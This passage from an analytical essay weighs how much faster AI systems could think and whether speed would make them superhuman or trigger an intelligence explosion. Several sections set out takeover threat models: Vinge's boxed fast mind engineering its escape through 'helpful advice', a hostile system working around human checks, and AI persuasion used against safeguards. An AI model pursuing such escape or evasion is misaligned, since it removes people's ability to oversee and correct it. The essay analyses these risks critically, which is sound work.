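Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how fast current and near-future hardware could run language models. They found that designs could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second for each user, but that 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms. Quadrupling the memory speed only about tripled the output of a model with 405 billion parameters, because the chips still had to wait for one another. Sankaralingam, who worked on the study, puts the limit for established technology at about 5,000 tokens a second, and thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 would require new algorithms and more flexible hardware.

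Gwern Branwen, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, is more optimistic. A Llama model on Cerebras hardware completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds, and he would not be surprised if engineers could reduce this to about 10 milliseconds. They could invent a programming language that needs fewer tokens, train the model to reason more briefly, remove layers, build the remaining layers directly into a chip, and run the chip at very high clock speeds while submerged in coolant. To make up for lost quality, they could run ten copies at once and have another model choose the best answer.

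Most of these methods already exist in some form, and the HC1 shows that hardwiring works. But the 150-fold gain is a guess about their combined effect, and the methods overlap. Pruning a model and removing its layers, for example, both depend on finding parts that it can do without, so using one would leave less for the other to remove. The speed claim also assumes that the model still thinks as well as a person, which may not be true once it has lost most of its layers.

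An engineer who replied to Erdil's post proposed giving every parameter its own circuit, so that none had to be fetched from memory. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it would need about as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. Erdil answered that a version with a million billion circuits, closer to the scale of a brain, would cover about two square kilometres if it were a single chip. Even light could cross that chip only about 300,000 times a second, and the engineer had put the brain's rate at about 1,000 steps a second, so the machine would be about 300 times faster. The engineer replied that designers would divide the work among many smaller chips and pass results from one to the next. That would keep all the circuits busy, but it wouldn't shorten the time a signal takes to travel from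 the first chip to the last.

A rough calculation shows how distance and heat together limit the speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. A machine with the same layout as the brain, running a million times faster, would need signals that travel at a third of the speed of light. It could therefore be at most three times as wide as a brain, or about half a metre across. Erdil estimates that a brain does about as much computing as one H100, which uses 700 watts, while a brain uses 20. Running a million times faster would then take as much computing as a million H100s. They would use 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station, and no known cooling system could remove that much heat from a machine half a metre across.

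At 10,000 times brain speed, the limits are much looser. The machine could be about 45 metres across and would use about 7 megawatts. Stratechery quotes an Anthropic announcement that the company is renting more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a single data centre, so a 7-megawatt machine would be fairly ordinary. Estimates of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and future chips will use less energy. Still, a speed-up of 10,000 times seems physically possible, while a speed-up of a million times would need a kind of hardware that nobody has built.

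### Time taken on whole tasks

A model that generates tokens faster also finishes whole tasks faster, but by a smaller factor. Cerebras compared the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that includes legal, financial and engineering work. The Ultrafast version generated tokens up to 14 times faster but finished the tasks only 5.6 times faster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it finished 6.9 times faster.

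An agent also has to open files, run programs and wait for the results, and none of this gets faster when the model does. If writing on the GDPval tasks was 14 times faster, it had taken up about 88 percent of the original time. Even a model that wrote instantly would still have needed the other 12 percent, so it would have finished just under nine times faster. Engineers could raise that limit by speeding up the tools, but some steps, such as a laboratory experiment or a reply from a colleague, would take as long as before.

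How quickly a model solves a problem also depends on how many tokens it writes. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that takes an expert half an hour. At 54 tokens a second, the model also needs about half an hour, so it is no faster than the expert. At 750 tokens a second, it needs a little over two minutes.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Anthropic used its model to write the low-level software that lets AI systems run on a new AMD chip. According to the company, this cut the work from up to 12 months to about three days, roughly 120 times faster by the calendar. Much of that gain may come from working without breaks. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours in a year, and three days contain 72 hours, so the ratio in working hours is closer to 28. Both ratios use the longest time Anthropic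 gave for the human work, and neither comes from a timed trial of people and the model on the same job.

Another example from 2026 gives a much larger ratio but is weaker evidence about speed. A widely used American standard for digital signatures, which show that a message is genuine, depends on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explaining their origin. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best-known theory was that an NSA employee had made them from a humorous phrase. People searched for the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a reward for the answer. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the theory. Claude found the answer in under half an hour, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old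 Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a program that reproduced the method.

Claude solved the puzzle in half an hour after people had failed for three years, mainly because it tried a better idea. That reflects the quality of its thought more than its speed. The ratio between the two times, more than 50,000 to one, doesn't measure how much faster Claude thought, because the people had worked on the puzzle only occasionally and many had followed a false lead. Once someone suspected the clock, an ordinary program could test the possible times.

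### Thinking time at different speeds

The table shows how much thinking time a machine would fit into one calendar day if it ran nonstop and thought as well as a competent person.

| Speed-up | Thinking time per day | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | Well supported for many writing and programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 16 times faster than people speak at its standard speed, and Anthropic's figures for the AMD work imply a ratio of about 28 in working hours. |
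| 100 | About 3 months | Partly supported. GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 225 times faster than people speak in Ultrafast mode, and the AMD work was about 120 times faster by the calendar, but long tasks usually gain less than writing speed does. |
| 10,000 | About 27 years | Physically plausible, but no capable system comes close. The HC1 writes about 5,000 times faster than people speak, using a small and much weaker model. |
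| 1,000,000 | About 2,700 years | Speculative. It depends on hardware that nobody has built, and with present chips the heat alone would rule it out. |

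## Would a human-level mind running at high speed have superhuman power?

Speed would make a human-level mind superhuman at work that is almost all thinking, such as mathematics and much of programming. It would help far less with work that has to wait for cells to grow, ships to arrive or people to make decisions. Much of the disagreement about fast minds is over how much clever planning could reduce this waiting.

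### How the world looks to a fast mind

Vinge used speed to argue against confinement, the proposal to lock a powerful AI system away and let out only its answers. He asked the reader to imagine being locked up at home, with little information from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely produce "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge called this kind of machine "weak superhumanity" because it differs from a human mind only in speed. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years for the machine.

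The speed difference also puts the prisoner at a disadvantage. If a master took one minute to type a reply, the wait would feel like almost two years for the prisoner. In what felt like ten years, it might receive five short messages, so it would have to plan its escape knowing very little about how the masters were reacting. Vinge's conclusion is convincing if the prisoner already understands the masters well, but less so if it has to learn about them from these messages.

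Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom adds that if a friend dropped a teacup, a mind at 10,000 times human speed could watch it fall for several hours. This is somewhat too long, since a cup falls from a table in about 0.4 seconds, which would feel like just over an hour. The emulation could also write the thesis in an afternoon only if the research needed no laboratory.

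The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the effect of speed with a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, who barely move. He says the film is slowed about 100 times, although the frame rates suggest about 26. He then asks viewers to imagine a year in which AI systems worldwide make decisions 10 million times faster than people. To such systems, people would look like plants or rocks, and they would be made of useful carbon. People show little regard for plants, so Critch thinks it is easy to see how such a year could end with no humans left. He likes the argument because it does not depend on a particular account of how AI goes wrong, or on whether one system or millions are in charge.

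Present chips could not support a 10-million-fold speed gap, but a smaller one would still matter. At 100 times human speed, a machine would have about four days to think during a one-hour meeting. But the comparison with plants is imperfect, because slow organisations can prepare for a faster opponent. People can cut down a tree because they have hands and saws, and the tree cannot prepare for them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a chain store, which may take months to decide anything but can respond to a shoplifter at once because its managers arranged in advance for staff to be there. People could likewise install automatic cut-offs or use other AI systems to watch a fast one, but these defences would work only against moves that somebody had foreseen, and only if the watching systems were trustworthy.

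### Many workers with the same knowledge

The owners of a digital mind can also copy it, and Bostrom points out that each copy starts with everything its predecessors have learned. A human surgeon or engineer needs more than twenty years of upbringing and training, while a second digital engineer can be ready in the time it takes to copy a file, if there is enough hardware to run it. The copies would begin with the same goals and might also share memories, so they might waste less effort on rivalry than a human organisation does.

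*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that numbers alone could make human-level AI dangerous. Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. The essay estimates that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. This rough estimate assumes that the system arrives around 2036, and it takes its figures for computing power from a report that used the human brain as a guide. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies rather than hundreds of millions, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at the lower speed would do as much thinking in a year as 10 million people who never slept.

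An operator with a fixed amount of hardware has to give up a great deal of total work to run one mind very fast, because the same chips could run many slower minds. But running more minds doesn't help when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

A large group also does not always think better than a small one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is. Identical copies may do worse than a human committee because they are likely to make the same mistakes. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 5* had counted major advances in science and technology, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on graphene,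 a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable experiment in the area had become extremely hard. The count is informal and the two disagreed about the cause of the decline, but it would still be a mistake to assume that a million times as many researchers would make a million times as many discoveries.

### The dog that thinks fast

Vinge doubted that speed was the most important thing. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain "any human insight" from "a thousand years of doggy living", and plainly expected that it would not. Hutter similarly argued that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a mind that is better than a human one and not just faster. He concluded that it would be profoundly different from the weak kind, which is only faster, and that most speculation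 about superintelligence had described only the weak kind.

Chalmers also assumes that speed alone is not intelligence, but he does so to keep his argument clear rather than as a finding. The assumption settles whether to call a fast mind more intelligent, but leaves open how much that mind could do. He measures intelligence by behaviour, and a faster system behaves differently whenever there is a deadline. If two chess players are equally good, one who has a day for each move will usually beat one who has a minute.

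The dog also lacks abilities that a human-level mind would have from the start, such as language and writing. People got from stone tools to spacecraft with brains that hardly changed, mostly by building on what others had worked out. That history doesn't prove that one fast mind could do the same alone, because it involved billions of people who corrected one another and tested their ideas against the world. A single mind that thought for a thousand years might well keep returning to the same ideas without making progress.

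Some insights may be as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs, and a human-level machine would miss them however fast it ran. But its human opponents would miss them too, and to win a contest with them, it only needs to have good ideas sooner than they do. So although the dog example is a strong reason to distinguish speed from quality of thought, it is only a weak reason to think a fast human-level mind would be harmless.

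### Which problems yield to more time?

Hutter uses games to show how much the value of extra thinking time can vary. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, after which more time doesn't help. A computer could in principle play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no feasible computer could finish that search, so a chess player can keep benefiting from more time. Many AI methods give better answers the longer they run, although on realistic learning problems they often level off before reaching the best answer.

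Outside games, a lack of information often limits progress more than a lack of thinking does. Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to ask how much more a project would achieve if only intelligence increased. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny measurement errors grow so quickly that even a far better mind could predict only slightly further ahead.

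Amodei's best example on the other side is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial system it comes from since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. At 10,000 times human speed, 25 years of thinking takes less than a day. Some of those years went on experiments that the idea may have needed, so the true saving would have been smaller. But the case suggests that in some fields people already know most of the facts and no one has yet connected them. Amodei is describing a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so a human-level one would probably make such connections less often.

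### A sped-up society from inside and outside

Hutter imagines a society of human-like minds living in a virtual world. If faster computers sped up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice no change. They could detect the speedup only by observing the outside world, where everything would seem to slow down but people would seem no less intelligent.

People outside would see the inhabitants speed up. For a while, these observers could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would fail to keep up, and what they saw might be indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter concludes that computing speed could grow without limit while nobody on either side observed an intelligence explosion, because life would feel ordinary to the people inside and the people outside would no longer understand enough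 to judge.

Hutter thinks the danger to outsiders depends on whether the society keeps turning more matter into computers. If it does, it would compete with people for resources, and he expects people to lose. A society that only improved a fixed stock of computers might be strange and fascinating but harmless. The expansion would cause the contest over resources, and high speed would only make it shorter.

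Hutter also considers the case described by the speed claim, in which the mind speeds up and its surroundings do not. The mind then has more time to reflect on each observation, so its decisions should improve, but it also receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information, though he is much less sure of this than of the opposite limit, on how much information a slow mind can use.

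### The parts of a job that do not speed up

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, called Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of a job that consists of thinking, and s the number of times faster the thinking becomes. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the thinking now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up of the whole job:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

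| Share of the job that is thinking (p) | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 909 | 999 |

If a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one on experiments, a mind 10,000 times faster would do the thinking in about eight hours but still need a year for the experiments. The project would finish only about ten times faster. Raising the speed to a million times human speed would save less than eight more hours. Once the speed is high, the share of the job that is thinking matters much more than any further increase in speed, so disputes about whether machines could run at 10,000 or a million times human speed are less important than they look.

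Yudkowsky and Soares accept that when one part of a task speeds up, the rest still limits how fast the whole task can be done. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, of which an hour is spent choosing groceries. But they deny that the slow part of scientific work has a fixed length.

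### Can thought replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways a fast thinker could spend less time waiting for test results. It could find the answer in existing observations. It could look for a quicker test that was just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests side by side. It could combine several experiments into one and then untangle the results, which would be hard. It could build better equipment. For example, instead of ordering many drugs separately from a laboratory, it could order one bacterium with the genes to make all of them. It could also skip the test and build a device that would work if any of its ten best guesses was right.

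These methods change the calculation. Suppose the fast mind in the ten-year project uses an extra thousand years of its own time to redesign the experiments, and this halves the time they take. The extra thinking takes 37 days of calendar time and saves six months, so the project takes a little over seven months instead of a year. The figures are invented, but they show why Amdahl's law can mislead if we treat p as fixed. When a mind thinks this fast, it makes sense to do a huge amount of thinking to save a little waiting. Engineers already do something similar with space probes, which they plan in great detail because they can't keep launching new ones to find out what goes wrong.

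Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say it waited eight years for a test on new data, until astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. In their view, the wait did not delay any real progress, because the theory already explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They seem to count the eight years from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction for the bending that was half the correct size. It helps their case that he found the correct value by further reasoning, without eclipse data, and finished the theory in late 1915.

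The Mercury evidence gives the argument less support. Astronomers had found the irregularity in Mercury's orbit by comparing observations that went back more than a century. Thought could replace a new test in 1915 because slow observation had already supplied the data. A fast mind in 1700 would have had no known irregularity to explain. Planetary motion is also an unusually simple subject, with few quantities and very precise measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that someone with spacecraft could have tested general relativity in under a day by putting clocks on satellites, but building the spacecraft would have taken far longer.

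Their other case is the Human Genome Project, which read out the full sequence of human DNA. By their account, its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. That is about 15 percent faster than planned, while the speed claim needs factors of a hundred or more. Better evidence is that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. Even if "most" means only half, they worked more than five times faster than in the previous eleven years. So people thinking at human speed did remove a serious bottleneck, but it took them about a decade, and part of the solution was building new machinery.

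Amodei, who worked in biology before he led an AI company, gives an estimate between the extremes. He thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, because many discoveries are independent and laboratories could pursue them at the same time. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time, and researchers have to repeat experiments a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He expects AI to find ways round some of these limits eventually, perhaps by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. A tenfold gain would be revolutionary, but it is small given that he imagines millions of copies of a mind better than a Nobel laureate's, running up to 100 times faster than a person.

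In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that getting good at most things requires practice, which means making one slow, expensive attempt after another in the real world. Programming is an exception because the written record contains the work itself, whereas for raising money from investors or negotiating with a militia it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed thinks simulation can't replace practice because some of the facts don't exist yet. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a product until they have seen it. He illustrates his argument with a twelve-hour board game that he rarely gets to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and it usually fails within five minutes.

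Reed argues against the idea that an AI system confined to a data centre could become superhuman at everything. His argument is weaker against the claim about speed, because a human-level mind already negotiates about as well as a competent person and needs practice only to get better. A million copies could also practise in a million conversations at once, each getting a reply within minutes, and pool what they learned. But parallel practice wouldn't speed up lessons that take years to arrive, such as whether a drug causes cancer a decade later or whether an ally keeps a promise. Thought can probably replace much of the experimentation, but neither historical case comes close to showing that it can replace nearly all of it. For work with a large physical part, an overall speedup of around ten times seems easier to defend than one of a thousand times, at least until the system has built faster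 equipment.

Scientists may already be reaching this limit. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on discussions with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the checking of AI-generated ideas a new bottleneck in science. Amdahl's law predicts such a bottleneck when AI makes ideas faster to generate but not faster to test.

### Where speed buys the most

Software and mathematics gain the most from speed, since nearly all the work takes place inside a computer. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for a human referee. Programmers have to wait for programs to run, but that usually takes seconds or minutes. Even in these fields, waiting for people can slow the work. Reed notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a test of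 programming skill. A fast programmer who wanted to satisfy those maintainers would have to wait for their opinion.

Speed is only partly useful in conversation, because the other person reads and thinks at the usual speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities, measured what speed adds in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, had them chat by text with an AI system or a human persuader without telling them which, and asked again. Across several experiments, the human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems still shifted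 opinion by 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They also limited some of the AI systems to human speed and length. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points at full speed, but tied with them when limited to human speed and length.

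This is close to a small-scale test of the speed claim. At a human pace, the systems were as persuasive as very good human debaters, and at their own pace they were more persuasive than any group of people in the study. But the experiment changed speed and message length together, so their effects can't be separated. Much of the advantage seems to have come from the volume of what the AI said. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and across the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

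The AI wrote at least 500 times faster than the coached debaters, but its effect on opinion was only about 1.4 times as large. Human reading speed probably explains part of this difference. In a typical conversation the AI sent about 1,900 words, which would take roughly eight minutes to read, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A system ten times faster could hardly have fitted more in. It could have held more conversations at once, which computers do easily, but the experiment did not test this.

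Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. All of these conversations took place by text, between strangers, with people who were paid to take part. They are good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade a wary engineer to switch off a safeguard.

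Manufacturing would gain far less from a faster mind. A robot arm that moved 100 times faster would probably break, and each movement would take 10,000 times as much energy, because the energy of motion rises with the square of speed. Concrete also takes time to set, and paint takes time to dry. A fast mind could design a better factory in an afternoon, but workers and machines would have to build it at their ordinary pace.

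Some of the work in war is limited by thinking speed and some by physical processes. A fast mind could aim, dodge and change its plans while a human commander was still reading the first report, and it could break into computer networks as quickly as it did other software work. But its drones would fly no faster than their motors allowed, and they would still need fuel, ammunition and repairs.

A hostile system could rely on the activities in which speed helps most. It could earn money by writing software, deal with thousands of people at once, and pay some of them to do its physical work, though it would have to wait while they did it. It would also ignore some of the limits on Amodei's list, such as the laws and ethics that slow biology down. Clinical trials, for example, take years largely because researchers must protect their patients and prove that a drug works. A system that didn't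 care about patients could skip the trials, but its cell cultures would still take just as long to grow.

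## Would a human-level system soon lead to a much smarter one?

AI research is one of the jobs that fast human-level minds should speed up most, because nearly all of it takes place on computers. If those minds soon designed a superintelligence, the strong claim would apply even though people had built only a faster mind. AI is probably already speeding up research at at least one leading company, but nobody has shown that this speed-up causes further speed-ups.

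### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that surpasses people at everything, including designing machines. It could design a better machine than any people could design. Since people designed it, it could design one better than itself, and its successor could do the same.

One weakness of the argument is that a machine cleverer than any single engineer might still be a worse designer than the thousands of engineers who would have built it, though running many copies of it could make up the difference. The argument also leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 5 percent more intelligent than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine then designs a better one, but none is ever more than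 about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

- **Equivalence:** there will be human-level AI.
- **Extension:** human-level AI will soon lead to AI that is more intelligent than any human.
- **Amplification:** AI of that kind will soon lead to superintelligence.

Each premise applies only if nothing stops capable designers from using their abilities. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research could stop them.

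Good's reasoning starts from a machine that already surpasses people, so it supports only amplification (the step from smarter-than-human AI to much smarter AI), not extension (the step from human-level AI to smarter-than-human AI). Chalmers supports extension by pointing to the steady advance of computer technology, which makes it natural to expect something better soon after human-level AI. High speed is another reason, since fast machines could do in months the thinking that would take human researchers decades.

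Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still expect people to have a long time to prepare. The more alarming forecasts depend on a separate argument that each step would take less time than the one before.

### The speed explosion

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 timetable contained such an argument, and Chalmers quotes a shorter version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' thinking, and that human-level machines have taken over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of thinking in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months. The total is

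2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. This is always less than four, so speed would grow beyond any limit before the four years were up. Chalmers adds that if each new machine were also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence would grow without limit in the same period.

Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers acknowledges, but a limit on speed would not by itself end the process. Thirteen doublings would make the machines 8,192 times faster, which is close to the 10,000-fold speed-up that seems physically possible. If they got no faster after that, they would do two years' worth of thinking in about two hours. They could still produce a successor 10 percent more intelligent every two hours, provided that the work required only thinking.

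The sum holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and nothing else. If each doubling also took six months to manufacture and install new chips, ten doublings would take nine years instead of four, and no later doubling could take less than six months. In his original article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity, meaning an explosion of this kind, by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

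### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the assumption that each improvement in AI would take the same amount of thinking as the last. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to make them much smarter than humans. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live in deeper water.

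His examples come from several industries. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding labour and capital. Over that period, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen.

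Thorstad accepts that machines would be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge. But he argues that ideas get harder to find because of the problems themselves, so they would get harder for machine researchers to find too.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the work gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers get faster. The table repeats the four-year calculation with different assumptions.

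| Thinking needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Years taken by the first four doublings | Total for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 14% more | 2, 1.14, 0.65, 0.37 | 4.7 years |
| 50% more | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit; the pace stays steady |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | No limit; the pace slows down |

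The 14 percent row uses Thorstad's semiconductor figure. At one doubling every two years, the industry completed about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while its productivity fell eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the last. An increase of that size would delay the speed explosion by only eight months. Thorstad warns that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but the researchers' speed compounds faster. After 13 doublings, the next one would need nearly six times as much thinking as the first, and the machines would do that thinking 8,192 times faster.

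His example is a bigger problem for the assumption that thinking is the only input. Moore's law also depended on laboratories and factories, which a faster mind could not speed up nearly as much as thinking. Many forecasters also expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, if it had not ended already. Once hardware stopped getting faster, the problems would keep getting harder, but the researchers would no longer speed up to compensate.

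Thorstad also thinks that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified such extreme growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and he cites a projection that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

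The population example is a good reason to expect any intelligence explosion to end, but it doesn't show at what level. Intelligence could level off far above the human range.

### Waiting for computing power

To test an idea for improving AI, researchers train models with it, which uses a lot of expensive chips. If a company's researchers suddenly thought 10,000 times faster, the company would have no more chips than before. By the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

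Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland tested this objection with a 2025 thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagined an AI company whose staff had only a week to do research but could use as much computing power as a normal company uses in a year. If computing power were all that limited research, this company would make about as much progress in its week as the normal company makes in a year. Anyone who expects it to make much less progress must think that researchers' time matters a great deal, and so has a reason to expect a company with much faster researchers to make much more.

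The argument is persuasive against the view that thinking time makes no difference, but it doesn't prove that a large increase in thinking time would help as much as a large decrease would hurt. A kitchen with ten stoves and ten cooks would produce far less food if it lost nine of the cooks, but it wouldn't produce ten times as much if it hired ninety more. AI companies may likewise already employ about as many researchers as their supply of chips can support.

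Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula that falls between these views. In this formula, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same chips, 100 times as much labour would produce discoveries 10 times faster, and 10,000 times as much would produce them 100 times faster. But the formula assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If testing an important idea takes some minimum amount of computing, the gains will stop once researchers have cut every experiment to that minimum.

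### Running out of human data

Training also needs data. Language models learn from at least 100,000 times as much text as a person ever takes in, and people wrote most of it. Forethought, a research organisation, asked in 2026 whether a shortage of data would prevent an intelligence explosion driven by better software running on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

It predicts two problems. First, today's models understand the standard techniques of AI partly because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that use them. No such material will exist for a technique that a machine has just invented, so the machine could match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invents. Second, companies improve their training data by paying experts to demonstrate difficult work, and no human could demonstrate work beyond human ability.

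Forethought argues that these problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose the step from human-level AI to something a little better would have taken four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, one month. If the lack of human data made each step 50 percent longer, they would take six months and six weeks, so the second step would still be much shorter. Machines could also make their own data by thinking for a long time about each example, or by setting themselves problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

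The example assumes that the steps were already getting shorter and that each step has the same handicap. Forethought defends the second assumption by arguing that no step above human level can draw on human expertise, so later steps don't lose anything that earlier ones had. That seems right about human data, but good data could still get harder to make as the machines' work became harder to check.

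Forethought makes a bigger concession about computing power. Some software improvements work better when companies train larger models, so software might improve only half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing. Forethought accepts that this slowdown "could very plausibly block" an explosion. It also thinks a lack of data could significantly delay its starting point, when machines alone can do AI research as well as people alone.

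### How fast is AI research going now?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

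METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR mainly used an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

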